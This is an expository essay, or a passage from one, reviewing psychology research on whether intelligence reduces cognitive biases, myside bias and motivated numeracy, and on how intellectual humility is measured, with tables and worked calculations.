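The division between fast errors and slow corrections is too simple, however, because fast answers can also be right. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2018 experiment by Thompson and colleagues in which more able people were more likely to give the right answer at once. Someone who has practised a rule long enough may no longer have a wrong first answer to override. Intelligence could then improve reasoning without making people more inclined to doubt their first thoughts.

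### Which biases ability predicts

Much of the evidence comes from research on heuristics and biases, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began in the 1970s. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies in which many of the best-known biases did not correlate with cognitive ability, and a further experiment in which some biases did.

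| Bias | What people do | Did ability predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Choose differently when the same outcome is described as lives saved or lives lost | No |
| Anchoring | Let an irrelevant number pull their estimate towards it | No |
| Sunk cost | Carry on with something because they have already paid for it | No |
| Omission bias | Prefer a harm from doing nothing to a smaller harm from acting | No |
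| Conjunction effect | Judge a detailed story more likely than one part of it | No |
| Base-rate neglect | Ignore how common something is | No |
| Belief bias | Accept a bad argument because its conclusion is believable | Yes |
| Denominator neglect | Prefer 8 winning tickets in 100 to 1 in 10 | Yes |
| Probability matching | Guess red 70% of the time because 70% of the cards are red | Yes |
| Matching bias | In the Wason task, turn over the cards that the rule mentions | Yes |

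If 70% of outcomes are red, someone who always guesses red is right 70% of the time, while someone who matches the odds by guessing red 70% of the time is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Myside bias is among the biases that ability did not predict.

Stanovich and West use the model to predict which biases will correlate with ability. Ability should matter when people know the relevant principle, something alerts them to a conflict with their default answer, and overcoming that default takes sustained effort. Someone taking a test of belief bias might read that all birds lay eggs, that penguins lay eggs, and that penguins are therefore birds. Everyone is instructed to judge only whether the conclusion follows. It doesn't, but it is true, and ignoring that takes effort, which more able people manage more often. In a typical framing study, by contrast, each person sees either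 the "lives saved" or the "lives lost" version. Nothing alerts them that the wording matters, so more able people have no more reason than anyone else to resist its influence.

The conjunction effect is a good test of the rule because researchers can show each person both statements in a problem or only one. In the classic problem, people read a description that makes Linda sound like a feminist activist, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Burgoyne and colleagues showed people both statements, and accuracy correlated at 0.39 with scores on Raven's matrices. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, gave each person only one version of a conjunction problem, and ability made no detectable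 difference, so both results match the rule's predictions.

Anchoring fits this pattern less well. Mandel and colleagues again gave each person one version, yet people one standard deviation above average in ability showed an anchoring effect about 15% smaller than average. This link was only just statistically significant. Outcome bias, judging a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew, also fits less well. The 2008 abstract lists it among the biases unrelated to ability, but Mandel and colleagues cite the same paper as showing a link, and found one themselves.

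### The bias blind spot

People who don't notice their own biases may conclude that they have few. Psychologists call the tendency to see more bias in others than in oneself the bias blind spot. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich reported in 2012 that this blind spot was, if anything, larger in people with greater cognitive ability. Mandel and colleagues reported that it was also larger in people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking. They also reported that performance on tests of the biases themselves was generally unrelated to cognitive ability.

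In 2015 Scopelliti and colleagues found that the bias blind spot had no correlation with verbal scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, and a small negative correlation with mathematics scores. Both teams relied on self-reported scores, which can be wrong. Mandel and colleagues therefore gave adults in Canada and the United States a short reasoning test. They also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they and the average survey respondent showed each of several biases.

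| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 653 | 404 |
| Average rating of own bias | 4.20 | 4.36 |
| Average rating of others' bias | 4.73 | 4.84 |
| Correlation of ability with the blind spot | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Correlation of open-mindedness with the blind spot | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Correlation of ability with rating of own bias | −0.17 | 0.01 |
| Correlation of ability with rating of others' bias | −0.02 | 0.20 |

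A correlation of 0.20 is small. In the first experiment, people one standard deviation above average in ability had a blind spot about a fifth of a point larger than average. That experiment used Scopelliti's list of biases, so the choice of biases can't explain why the two teams disagreed, but misreported test scores might.

The second experiment tested whether more able people rate themselves as less biased than the average respondent because they really are, by measuring all six of the biases people had rated. More able people did show less anchoring, outcome bias and belief bias, so some of their confidence was deserved. But their better performance did not statistically explain their larger blind spots. People who claimed a bigger advantage over others on a given bias were less prone to it for only one of the six, the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality spreads to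 other qualities.

This counts against the flattering explanation, but not decisively. Each participant saw only one version of each problem, so Mandel and colleagues scored bias by comparing their answer with the average answer to the other version. These scores reflect a lot of ordinary disagreement as well as bias, so they could easily fail to explain a real link.

The last two rows of the table raise another difficulty. In the first experiment, more able people had larger blind spots because they rated themselves as less biased. In the second, they rated themselves about as biased as less able people did but rated others as more biased, which insight into their own minds can't easily explain. Mandel and colleagues suspect that much of the blind spot comes from the way researchers ask about it. Participants read that people in general show a bias and then rate the average respondent, so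 they have been told that the average respondent is biased but not that they themselves are. In the second experiment, 78% of people rated others above the midpoint of the scale, and 62% rated themselves above it. If more able people absorb these descriptions more fully, this could also produce the link with ability, though nobody seems to have tested that.

Even so, the results count against the idea that intelligence makes people humbler about their own thinking. Neither experiment gave any sign that more intelligent people, or people who endorse open-minded thinking, see themselves as closer to the average in bias.

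### The case that the gap is overstated

Many of the studies that found no link between ability and bias tested university students, who differ less in ability than the general population, so the true correlations are probably somewhat higher. A more serious limitation is that studies can't measure an individual's bias if they show each person only one version of a problem. If a participant sees a high anchor and estimates 60, researchers don't know what she would have estimated after a low one. They can only check whether the difference between the average estimates of the high-anchor and low-anchor groups shrinks as ability rises.

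That check needs a very large sample. Compared with an ideal study that measured each person's bias directly, the number of people required is larger by a factor of roughly

(2 × spread of answers within each version ÷ spread of bias between people)².

Suppose estimates have a standard deviation of 20 within each version, and the anchor's effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 10. The required sample then grows by a factor of (2 × 20 / 10)² = 16, from the 85 people who would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.30 in the ideal study to about 1,360. A study of a few hundred students may therefore find no link between ability and a bias even if one exists.

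Showing each person only one version of a question is the best way to test whether people notice a problem unprompted, since they usually meet only one version outside the laboratory. But this design is also the worst at measuring individual bias. Researchers can't solve this by showing everyone both versions, because seeing them together alerts people to the conflict. A student who reads that a programme will save 200 of 600 people, and then that 400 of the 600 will die, can see that the two descriptions are the same. Ability and bias may therefore appear unrelated in these studies because intelligent people really do fail to notice the problem, because individual bias is measured poorly, or both.

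Intelligence and rational thinking correlate substantially when researchers can score each person. Burgoyne and colleagues tested 331 people aged 18 to 35 from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Atlanta, about half of whom had attended college. The participants took three tests of fluid intelligence, three of working memory, four of attention control (the ability to stay on a goal and suppress automatic responses) and four of rationality.

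The analysis used latent variables, which are statistical estimates of what several tests have in common. They exclude whatever is specific to one test, including its measurement error. Rationality correlated at 0.54 with general intelligence, 0.56 with fluid intelligence, 0.49 with attention control and 0.44 with working memory.

These figures are much higher than the 0.20 to 0.35 that Stanovich and West report, but they come from an analysis that removes the noise in each test. Without that step, the correlations between single tests of fluid intelligence and single tests of rationality in Burgoyne's data average only about 0.25, which is within Stanovich and West's range. The higher figures, about twice as large, are the better guide to how closely the two qualities are related.

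The study also gave some support to Stanovich. A model that treated intelligence and rationality as the same thing fitted the data significantly worse than one that separated them. Scores on the rationality tests were also still correlated with each other after Burgoyne and colleagues controlled for general intelligence. It isn't clear why, but the cause could be a disposition to reflect, which the study did not measure, knowledge of probability, or just familiarity with this style of question. In earlier work by West and colleagues, thinking dispositions explained only 3% of the differences in rationality after controlling for SAT scores.

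Confidence may also affect how well people reason. Burgoyne and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Jackson and colleagues in which people did better on reasoning tests if they had higher fluid intelligence, were less confident, and required more evidence before committing to a decision. Together, these three factors accounted for all the variation the reasoning tests shared. If this result holds up, caution about one's own answers contributes to good reasoning in addition to intelligence.

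Burgoyne's measure of rationality also had weaknesses. It mostly reflected the conjunction problems and did little to explain performance on the Wason task, where the average score was 0.74 out of 10. Burgoyne and colleagues also dropped one of the four tests because more intelligent people did worse on it. In one of its questions, 1% of people have a skin cancer, a test for it is right 99.5% of the time, and participants had to estimate how likely a person with a positive result is to have the disease. In a group of 10,000 people, about 100 have the cancer and nearly all of them test positive, but so do about 50 of the 9,900 healthy people, so the answer is about 67%. Someone who ignores the base rate and says 99.5% is off by more than 32 points, while someone who guesses 50% is off by only 17. This scoring could penalise people who reasoned partway to the answer, and Burgoyne and colleagues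 add that some of the questions left out information or were confusing. But they accept that the result could also mean these tests don't measure a single ability to be rational.

### How many intelligent people reason badly

Stanovich and West reply that many intelligent people could still reason badly even if the corrected correlations are higher. How many depends on the correlation. The highest comes from Stanovich's own team, whose 20-subtest Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking correlated at 0.695 with a short test of verbal ability. If intelligence and rationality both follow a bell curve, the chance that an intelligent person is below average in rationality is as follows:

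| Correlation between intelligence and rationality | Person with an IQ of 115 | Person with an IQ of 130 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 38% | 26% |
| 0.54 | 26% | 10% |
| 0.695 | 17% | 3% |

If intelligence and rational thinking correlate at 0.30, very intelligent people who are less rational than average are common. At 0.695 they are rare, although about one in six people with an IQ of 115, a much larger group, are still less rational than average. The reply is therefore much stronger against the lower estimates than against the 0.695 from Stanovich's own test.

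The case that intelligent people can reason badly is even stronger if "reasoning badly" means getting the answers wrong instead of doing worse than other people. In Burgoyne's study, the average participant solved 2.33 of the seven conjunction problems. Each problem had two options, so random guessing would get 3.5 right on average. Someone two standard deviations above the sample's average on Raven's matrices would be expected to solve about 3.8, more than most participants but barely better than chance.

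Some of the answers scored as errors may be reasonable. A reader could take "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not a feminist, and so choose the longer description. Burgoyne and colleagues raise a similar doubt about a question on a man who works long hours on Wall Street, wears Armani suits and comes from a group with far more farmhouses than condos. The official answer is that he lives in a farmhouse, but if his description fits a condo owner 300 times better, the odds are about even. The bat-and-ball problem, however, has one clearly correct answer, and large numbers of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Princeton and Harvard, who could certainly have done the algebra, failed that problem or others like it.

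## Whether intelligence reduces myside bias

Unlike the bat-and-ball problem, questions such as whether gun laws cut crime or whether one's own drinking is harmful have answers that people care about. If intelligence made people readier to accept that they may be wrong, more intelligent people should favour their own side less when they weigh evidence on such questions. Psychologists have mostly found that they don't. Some have even argued that ability makes partisans more biased, but most later tests have not supported that claim.

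### How myside bias differs from belief bias

More intelligent people show less belief bias, the tendency to accept a bad argument because its conclusion is believable. In the penguin example of this bias, a fact the person knows interferes with her judgment of the argument. Myside bias differs in that the interference comes from an opinion she wants to be right about.

Stanovich and Toplak explain the difference with a distinction from the psychologist Robert Abelson. Anyone can check a testable belief, such as that health care is the second-largest item in the US federal budget. A distal belief, such as that Americans spend too much on health care, depends partly on values, so facts can weaken it but can't settle it. Distal beliefs often come from a person's general outlook, and some become convictions that people are emotionally committed to. If you heard that roses on another planet are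 always brown, you would accept it at once, but you would probably argue if you heard that everyone there considers left-handed people morally inferior.

Convictions also seem to damage calibration. Stanovich and Toplak cite a 2014 study by Fisher and Keil, which found that the closer a belief was to a conviction, the worse people were at judging how well they could argue for it. They almost always thought they could give good arguments when they could not.

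Belief bias and myside bias can overlap. *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning* (2023) describes four studies in which people judged whether the conclusions of short arguments followed logically. Their political ideology affected their answers when the arguments were about politics, but not when they were about other topics. Environmentalist views had a similar effect on answers about the environment. Paying people for correct answers did not eliminate the bias. These results suggest that even a purely logical task can produce myside bias if it touches on a conviction.

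### What happens when nobody warns people about bias

Psychologists measure myside bias by comparing how people treat the two sides of an issue. Toplak and Stanovich asked students to write arguments for and against proposals such as making students pay the full cost of their university education. The students wrote more arguments for their own side, and the size of the imbalance was unrelated to their cognitive ability. Klaczynski and colleagues asked people to criticise flawed experiments that either supported or contradicted their opinions. People with greater verbal ability wrote better criticisms of both kinds, but they were just as prone to judge the experiments they disagreed with more harshly.

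In another experiment, Stanovich and West told some Americans that a certain German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. They asked whether the United States should ban the car. Other participants read that the Ford Explorer, an American car, had this record and that Germany was considering a ban. The statistic was real and described the Explorer.

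| | German car in the United States | American car in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured banning its sale | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| Would not allow it on the streets | 73.7% | 39.2% |

The bias was as large among people above the median in intelligence as among those below it. Some of the gap may have causes other than bias, since an American may feel that German road safety is for Germans to decide, or may know people who have driven an Explorer for years without an accident. Each participant saw only one version, so nothing prompted them to ask whether they would have answered differently with the countries reversed. More intelligent people apparently did not ask themselves this more often than others.

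In 2007, Stanovich and West studied biases that come from people's own lives. In two experiments, 1,484 university students who differed in sex, smoking, drinking or religious belief judged a factual claim related to each difference. Smokers were less likely than others to acknowledge the harm of second-hand smoke, heavier drinkers were less likely to acknowledge the health risks of alcohol, and more religious students were more likely to think that religion makes people honest. Across eight comparisons, there was very little evidence that the more able students showed less of this bias. Stanovich and West eventually found myside bias on 15 issues, and it was no smaller in the more able group on any of them.

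But a belief can also cause a habit. A student who thinks alcohol is dangerous will probably drink less, so drinkers and non-drinkers would disagree about its risks even if both had weighed the evidence fairly. Beliefs affecting habits can't explain the differences between men and women, though men and women may have had different experiences relevant to the claim.

In their 2013 review, Stanovich, West and Toplak suggested that differences in instructions explain why intelligence predicts belief bias but not myside bias. In a typical test of belief bias, researchers tell people to assume that every premise is true, even one such as "All things that are smoked are good for the health." More intelligent people are better at following this instruction. In the studies of myside bias, researchers don't tell people to set their opinions aside. This fits Stanovich's model of the mind, in which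 intelligence helps people override a response only once they see a need to.

However, the two kinds of test differ in more than their instructions. Tests of belief bias mostly use facts about topics such as penguins and cigarettes, while tests of myside bias use issues such as abortion and tuition fees. The experiments with political arguments asked about logic on topics people cared about, and the bias remained, so missing instructions are unlikely to be the whole explanation. More recently, Stanovich and Toplak have put more weight on how strongly people hold the belief.

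By the review's own account, most participants were also university students, whose narrower range of ability shrinks correlations. But a narrower range would not shrink a correlation to zero, and several of the correlations in the review were zero.

Measurement is a more serious problem. People who show strong myside bias on one issue do not tend to show it on others, so a score based on one issue is a poor measure of general bias, and intelligence could hardly predict it well. Because of this inconsistency, and because some beliefs reliably produce more bias than others, Stanovich and Toplak suggest that myside bias may be more a property of particular beliefs than a trait of people. If they are right, whether intelligent people show less bias depends mostly on which beliefs they are asked about.

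### The claim that ability makes partisans more biased

A person who is good with evidence could use that skill to defend her side. *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, by the Yale law professor Dan Kahan and three colleagues, reports a famous experiment that tested this. Participants saw the results of an invented skin cream trial and were asked whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than those who did not. The table they saw did not include the last column shown here.

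| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 84% |

People who used the cream were less likely to get better. About 75% of them improved (223 of 298), compared with about 84% of those who did not use it (107 of 128). Someone who looks only at the counts could wrongly conclude that the cream works, because 223 users got better while only 75 got worse, and only 107 people got better without it. According to *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, comparing fractions like these takes more time and effort than comparing whole numbers.

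Each of the 1,111 American adults in the experiment saw one of four tables. Two were about the cream, and one of these had the headings "better" and "worse" swapped so that the cream appeared to work. The other two used the same numbers to show in how many cities crime rose or fell, with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Participants also took a nine-question test of numeracy, which covers mathematical skill and the habit of thinking carefully about numbers. Numeracy is related to intelligence but narrower.

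Overall, 59% of people chose the wrong answer, more than the 50% expected from guessing. On the skin-cream problem, even people in the top half on numeracy were right only 48% of the time, but about the top tenth were right 75% of the time. On the gun-control problem, that top group was right only 57% of the time, and accuracy varied with their politics. The next table gives the estimated advantage, in percentage points, of people who answered seven numeracy questions correctly over people who answered three correctly, with margins of error at 95% confidence.

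| | Correct answer suited their politics | Correct answer went against their politics |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | +32 (± 20) | +11 (± 20) |
| Conservative Republicans | +21 (± 16) | +3 (± 16) |

Numeracy helped people mainly when they would like the correct answer, so the more numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data suited them than when it didn't. The gap was 25 points for the less numerate partisans.

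Kahan and colleagues think people check a result only when they dislike it. Suppose crime fell in 223 cities with a ban and rose in 75, while it fell in 107 cities without one and rose in 21. Crime fell in a larger share of the cities without a ban (84%, against 75%), but at a glance the ban seems to work. A liberal who supports the ban accepts that first impression, however good she is with numbers. A conservative has a reason to look again, but will find the mistake only if he is numerate enough to compare the shares.

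They also argue that such selective effort makes sense for each individual. One voter's opinion on gun control has almost no effect on policy, but she could lose her friends' trust by disagreeing with them about it. A clever person has as much to lose as anyone else and is better at finding reasons to agree with her friends.

More numerate people had an estimated advantage even at reading data they disliked, although it was too small to distinguish from zero, so the experiment does not show that they are worse at this. "More biased" means that the gap between the two columns was larger for them. The evidence for this was also fairly thin, because their gap was larger by 20 points, with a margin of error of 16.

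### What the replications found

Researchers disagree about how often others have replicated the result, partly because they use "replication" for two different findings. The first is that people read data more accurately when it suits their politics, and the second is that this bias grows with numeracy. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, list four successful replications, including one by Kahan and Ellen Peters with 1,596 people and one about climate change with 504 Australians. They also say that they reproduced the effect, but their data showed only the first finding.

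Connor and colleagues showed 746 people, mostly British, the same table of numbers as evidence on whether a stricter immigration policy reduced radicalisation. Political outlook affected how accurately people read the table, and this bias was neither larger nor smaller among more numerate people. The study is weak evidence on numeracy, because Connor and colleagues recruited fewer than half of the 1,600 people they planned to. Their numeracy test was also too easy to identify the most numerate people, with an average score of 5.37 out of 7. Before seeing the table, everyone also spent ten minutes researching the topic, which might have changed how they approached it.

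In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), Persson and colleagues ran a larger test, with hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance. They did not reproduce the central finding that bias grows with numeracy, though some later researchers class the results as mixed. In a Swedish study of immigration and crime, Lind and colleagues found instead that numeracy protected people somewhat against bias.

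Kahan and Peters had objected that some failed replications used small samples of easily recruited volunteers instead of typical Americans. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, designed their study to meet this objection. They used a panel chosen at random to represent the US population, which one of the original researchers had confirmed was representative enough. Their sample of 2,355 people was about twice as large as the original study's. Each person read a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

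People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. More numerate people were also more accurate, but by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the original topic, people below the median on numeracy were 19 points more accurate when the data suited them, compared with 2 points for those above it. That difference was in the opposite direction from Kahan's result, while the difference on taxes was in the same direction. Neither was statistically significant, and with five topics some variation like this is likely by chance.

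These failures are strong evidence against the idea that bias generally grows with ability. The best test so far found no sign of a general effect, though bias could still grow with ability on some topics or among the very numerate. But the failures do not show that ability removes bias. Suppose less numerate people read 40% of the tables correctly when the data suits them and 31% when it does not, while more numerate people read 60% and 51% correctly. The more numerate people are much more accurate, even about facts they dislike, but they are no more even-handed, because the gap is 9 points in both groups.

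The gap also depends on the topic. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), 1,114 Americans read similar tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on all of them, even though the parties disagreed sharply about the pandemic.

How a table presents data may affect myside bias more than who reads it. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, asked people to interpret data on whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns affected support for Islamic extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced political bias only slightly, but adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially. People evidently rely more on their opinions when the correct answer takes work to find.

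That result makes the lack of a link with numeracy more puzzling, since numerate people find the work easier and should be less tempted to skip it. One possible explanation is that being able to compare two percentages does not make someone notice that the comparison is needed. The tempting answer looks complete, so a numerate person may accept it without making the comparison.

### When favouring one's own view is reasonable

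By Bayes' rule, people often should not treat evidence for and against their side alike, although all this assumes that they should. Someone with good reasons for a belief should be suspicious of a study that contradicts it, just as a physicist should doubt a report of a perpetual motion machine.

Suppose Fay is 90% sure that banning concealed handguns reduces crime and 10% sure that it raises crime. Half of all studies on the question are sound and reach the right conclusion 90% of the time. The other half are flawed and reach it 50% of the time. Fay reads a study that concludes a ban raised crime.

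If the study is sound, she would expect this conclusion with a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The first product is the chance that bans raise crime and the study is right, and the second is the chance that they reduce crime and it is wrong. If the study is flawed, the probability is 0.5. The chance that it is sound is therefore

0.18 / (0.18 + 0.5) = 26%.

If the study had concluded that the ban reduced crime, the same calculation would give 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.5) = 62%. Fay should therefore rate the study as much more likely to be sound when she agrees with its conclusion. A psychologist who compared her two ratings would record a large myside bias, even though Fay made no mistake.

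Fay should still change her mind a little. A study picked at random would report a rise in crime 30% of the time if bans reduce crime, and 70% of the time if they raise it. Her confidence that bans reduce crime should fall to

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 79%.

If she stayed at 90%, or became surer of her view because the study looked so poor, Bayes' rule would not excuse her.

Stanovich and Toplak accept that favouring one's prior view is often rational, but Stanovich argues that this depends on where the prior came from. If Fay is 90% sure because she has read a lot of good research, she is entitled to use that knowledge when she judges a new study. But if she is that sure because people with her politics usually are, she is treating her outlook as evidence. If she had started at 50%, which may be all her evidence justifies, the calculation would have given each study a 50% chance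 of being sound.

The Bayesian defence works best for studies that ask people to rate the quality of an argument, and perhaps for the car experiment, where an American might have had some reason to think the Explorer safe. It works less well for Kahan's table, because participants were asked what the results showed, and 84% is larger than 75% whatever they believed beforehand. At most, a prior belief can justify checking a surprising result more carefully than an expected one.

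Prior beliefs do not seem to explain all of the political bias either. After Stagnaro and colleagues accounted for what people already believed about the facts, people were still about 8 points more accurate when the answer suited their politics. But a survey can't capture everything people believe, so some of this gap could reflect prior beliefs that weren't measured.

If the Bayesian defence is even partly right, the lack of a link between intelligence and myside bias reflects less badly on intelligent people than it seems to. Highly intelligent people with well-founded opinions should not treat both sides alike, so their bias scores should not be zero. Intelligence might make people more willing to ask whether their opinions are well founded. Most of the studies can't show whether it does, because they measure how differently people treat the two sides, not how much of that difference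 their evidence justifies.

### Why open-minded people are not less biased

People who score high on questionnaires designed to measure actively open-minded thinking show about as much myside bias as anyone else. Yet Jonathan Baron and colleagues have described this kind of thinking as a set of dispositions aimed at avoiding that bias. Stanovich and Toplak, who have worked on such questionnaires for 25 years, call the finding a paradox and concede that it doesn't fit well with their own account of what the questionnaires measure.

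The evidence comes from several methods and more than one laboratory. Open-minded students did not write more balanced arguments or rate arguments more fairly. In a 2016 study by Kahan and Corbin, liberals and conservatives who scored high on open-mindedness disagreed about climate change more than those who scored low. In a 2018 study, Stenhouse and colleagues found neither wider nor narrower disagreement among high scorers.

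Stanovich and Toplak suggest two explanations. In a problem such as the one about Linda the bank teller, most people sense at some level that two answers conflict, and an open-minded person may respond by thinking again. A question about a dangerous German car may produce no sense of conflict, so nothing prompts the same person to think again. Or she may notice the conflict but find it far harder to step back from a conviction than from a first guess about Linda. Baron's similar explanation is that people can sincerely endorse good standards of thinking and follow them on most subjects, yet fail to apply them to views they are strongly committed to.

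Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, looked for other traits that might predict the bias. In two preregistered studies, one about politics and one about COVID-19 vaccines, people judged whether statements were true or false. Only some of the statements favoured their own side. The researchers separated three ways of being misled: failing to tell true statements from false ones, being too ready to believe statements of any kind, and believing statements more readily when one likes them, which is myside bias.

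People who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, or who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, were better at telling true from false. But none of the 15 traits measured, which also included self-esteem, narcissism and intellectual humility, was reliably linked to myside bias across both studies. Each study aimed for only about 250 people, so they could easily have missed weak links, though they would probably have detected a strong link with reflection or open-mindedness.

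Han, Jayawickreme and Fleeson (2025) presented three studies at a psychology conference under the title *Myside Bias Can be a Sign of Good Thinking*. They reported that people who scored high on intellectual virtues such as humility and open-mindedness showed more myside bias, but also judged the arguments for their own side more accurately. Han and colleagues suggest that these people had thought their positions through, so their preference for their own side reflected careful analysis and personal values.

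The two findings are compatible because myside bias is a difference between two ratings. Suppose experts rate an argument for one side at 8 out of 10. A careless supporter rates it 6 and an opposing argument 5, so her bias is 1 point. A careful supporter rates them 8 and 5, so he is more accurate about his own side but has a bias of 3 points. Whether he is fair depends on how good the opposing argument is. If experts would also rate it 8, he has understood the other side badly. The optimistic interpretation therefore requires accuracy about opposing arguments as well as one's own.

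Knowledge of the subject may help where general ability and open-mindedness don't. *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts* describes a study of students who read texts on both sides of a scientific controversy. Students who knew more about the subject beforehand, and who better understood how science establishes its claims, divided their attention more evenly between the two sides and afterwards gave a more balanced set of arguments. This is a correlation, and fair-minded students may have learned more in the first place. But it is easier to state the other side's case after learning what it is, and students can score high on Raven's matrices without having learned it.

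## Whether more intelligent people are more intellectually humble

The lack of a link between intelligence and myside bias does not settle whether more intelligent people are humbler, because a person may argue only for her own side and still accept that she could be wrong. Psychologists who study humility directly mostly rely on questionnaires. More intelligent people score slightly higher in some of these studies but not in others, depending partly on which questionnaire they fill in.

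### What the questionnaires ask

*Expanding the Nomological Network of Intellectual Humility* (Bowes, 2019) reports that psychologists developed more than ten humility questionnaires in about four years. The most widely used is a short scale by Mark Leary and colleagues, according to *Measuring intellectual humility through situated behavior* (Rudnev, Rodriguez de la Rosa and colleagues, 2026). People rate how well statements such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong" describe them. The scale measures the metacognitive part of humility, which is how people privately regard their own beliefs.

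Elizabeth Krumrei-Mancuso and Steven Rouse wrote a longer scale of 22 statements. Some are also metacognitive, such as "I'm willing to change my mind once it's made up about an important topic". Others, such as "I welcome different ways of thinking about important topics", cover the interpersonal part of humility, which is how people treat those who disagree with them.

A person can have either part without the other. For example, a polite scientist may hear out her critics without ever doubting her theory. PsyPost's *Two forms of intellectual humility have opposite links to mental health* reports that the two parts relate to well-being in opposite directions. Scales that include the interpersonal part also measure more of a person's general agreeableness. In Bowes's sample of 573 people, agreeableness correlated at 0.27 with Leary's scale and at 0.44 with Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse's.

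### Whether people can report their own humility

People have to know their own failings to rate their own humility accurately, and people who lack humility are bad at this. Rudnev and colleagues call this the humility paradox. Suppose that Gus's true humility is 3 on a ten-point scale and Hana's is 7. Gus rates himself 6 because he has never noticed how often he dismisses people. Hana also rates herself 6 because she remembers every time she was stubborn. A self-report questionnaire would show no difference between them.

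Gus isn't lying. Psychologists can check for deliberate self-flattery with a separate set of questions that tempt people to claim unlikely virtues, but these questions don't catch sincere mistakes. Even an honest and perceptive person would struggle to answer accurately, because she would have to remember all her disagreements, judge how she behaved in each, and average the results.

Westbrook (2022), in *The Validity of the General Intellectual Humility Scale*, tested whether high scorers on Leary's scale think as humble people should. Among 481 people, those with higher scores were only slightly less likely, or no less likely, to hold beliefs that lack good evidence. They were also just as likely to call such beliefs certainly true, and they were no less politically divided over global warming.

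High scorers on humility, who readily agree that they may be wrong, also tended more to think that they are less biased than others, which is known as the bias blind spot. Bowes had found the same with all five humility scales she tested, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.38.

Humbler people may be right that they are less biased than others, in which case a larger measured blind spot would reflect accurate ratings. On Leary's scale, the larger blind spot came mostly from rating other people as more biased (r = 0.26), because high scorers rated their own bias about the same as low scorers did (r = −0.05). On the other four scales, humbler people rated themselves as less biased. Neither result shows whose ratings were correct, but both cast doubt on treating a high humility score as proof that a person sees her own faults.

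### Measuring humility in other ways

An overclaiming test asks people how familiar they are with a list of terms, rather than how humble they are. Researchers invented some of the terms, so anyone who claims to know those has overclaimed. One widely used version mixes real items such as the Gettysburg Address with invented ones such as the "Mississippi Purchase".

The test gives two scores, one for knowledge and one for caution:

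knowledge = z(share of real terms claimed) − z(share of invented terms claimed)

caution = −½ × [z(share of real terms claimed) + z(share of invented terms claimed)].

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. The table compares two hypothetical people.

| | Iris | Jon |
|---|---|---|
| Real terms claimed | 80% | 50% |
| Invented terms claimed | 20% | 5% |
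| Knowledge | 1.68 | 1.64 |
| Caution | 0 | 0.82 |

Iris and Jon are almost equally good at telling real terms from invented ones, but Jon claims to know far fewer terms. A researcher who counted only the invented terms each claimed to know would conclude that Jon knows his limits better, when he may just be reluctant to say yes.

Bowes found that people who scored higher on any of the five humility scales were better at telling real terms from invented ones (r = 0.25 to 0.41). Three of the scales also predicted more caution about claiming knowledge, but Leary's did not (r = 0.03). High scorers on Leary's scale therefore seem to know more without being more cautious. The test is narrow, though, because someone who admits to never having heard of an invented treaty may still refuse to reconsider their politics.

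Friends or colleagues can also rate a person's humility. They see how she treats people who disagree with her but not how sure she privately is, so their ratings are better suited to measuring the interpersonal part of humility.

Researchers can also measure humility by watching people argue. *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate* reports ratings of the humility that participants showed in real discussions. It found that agreeableness and openness were related to scores on Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse's questionnaire, but personality was mostly unrelated to the humility people showed in debate. This could mean that the questionnaire partly measures how pleasant people believe they are, or that one discussion is too little to reveal what someone is usually like.

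### How much humility depends on the situation

Rudnev and colleagues tried to measure behaviour more directly by asking about particular events. Participants recalled three recent differences of opinion: one of their own choice, one in which they turned out to be wrong, and one in which they turned out to be right. For each, they said how much, if at all, they had done six things, such as listening carefully to the other person. The final samples were 357 English speakers and 236 Spanish speakers in the United States, and 2,567 people interviewed in person in rural Honduras.

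People reported more humility about disagreements in which they had been wrong. Hondurans also reported more humility when they disagreed with someone of higher status, such as a parent or a boss. Honduran women reported slightly less humility than men because they more often recalled disagreements with people of lower status, such as their children.

Stable differences between people accounted for only 26% of the variation in humility among the English speakers, 19% among the Spanish speakers and 44% among the Hondurans. The rest came from people being humbler in some disagreements than in others.

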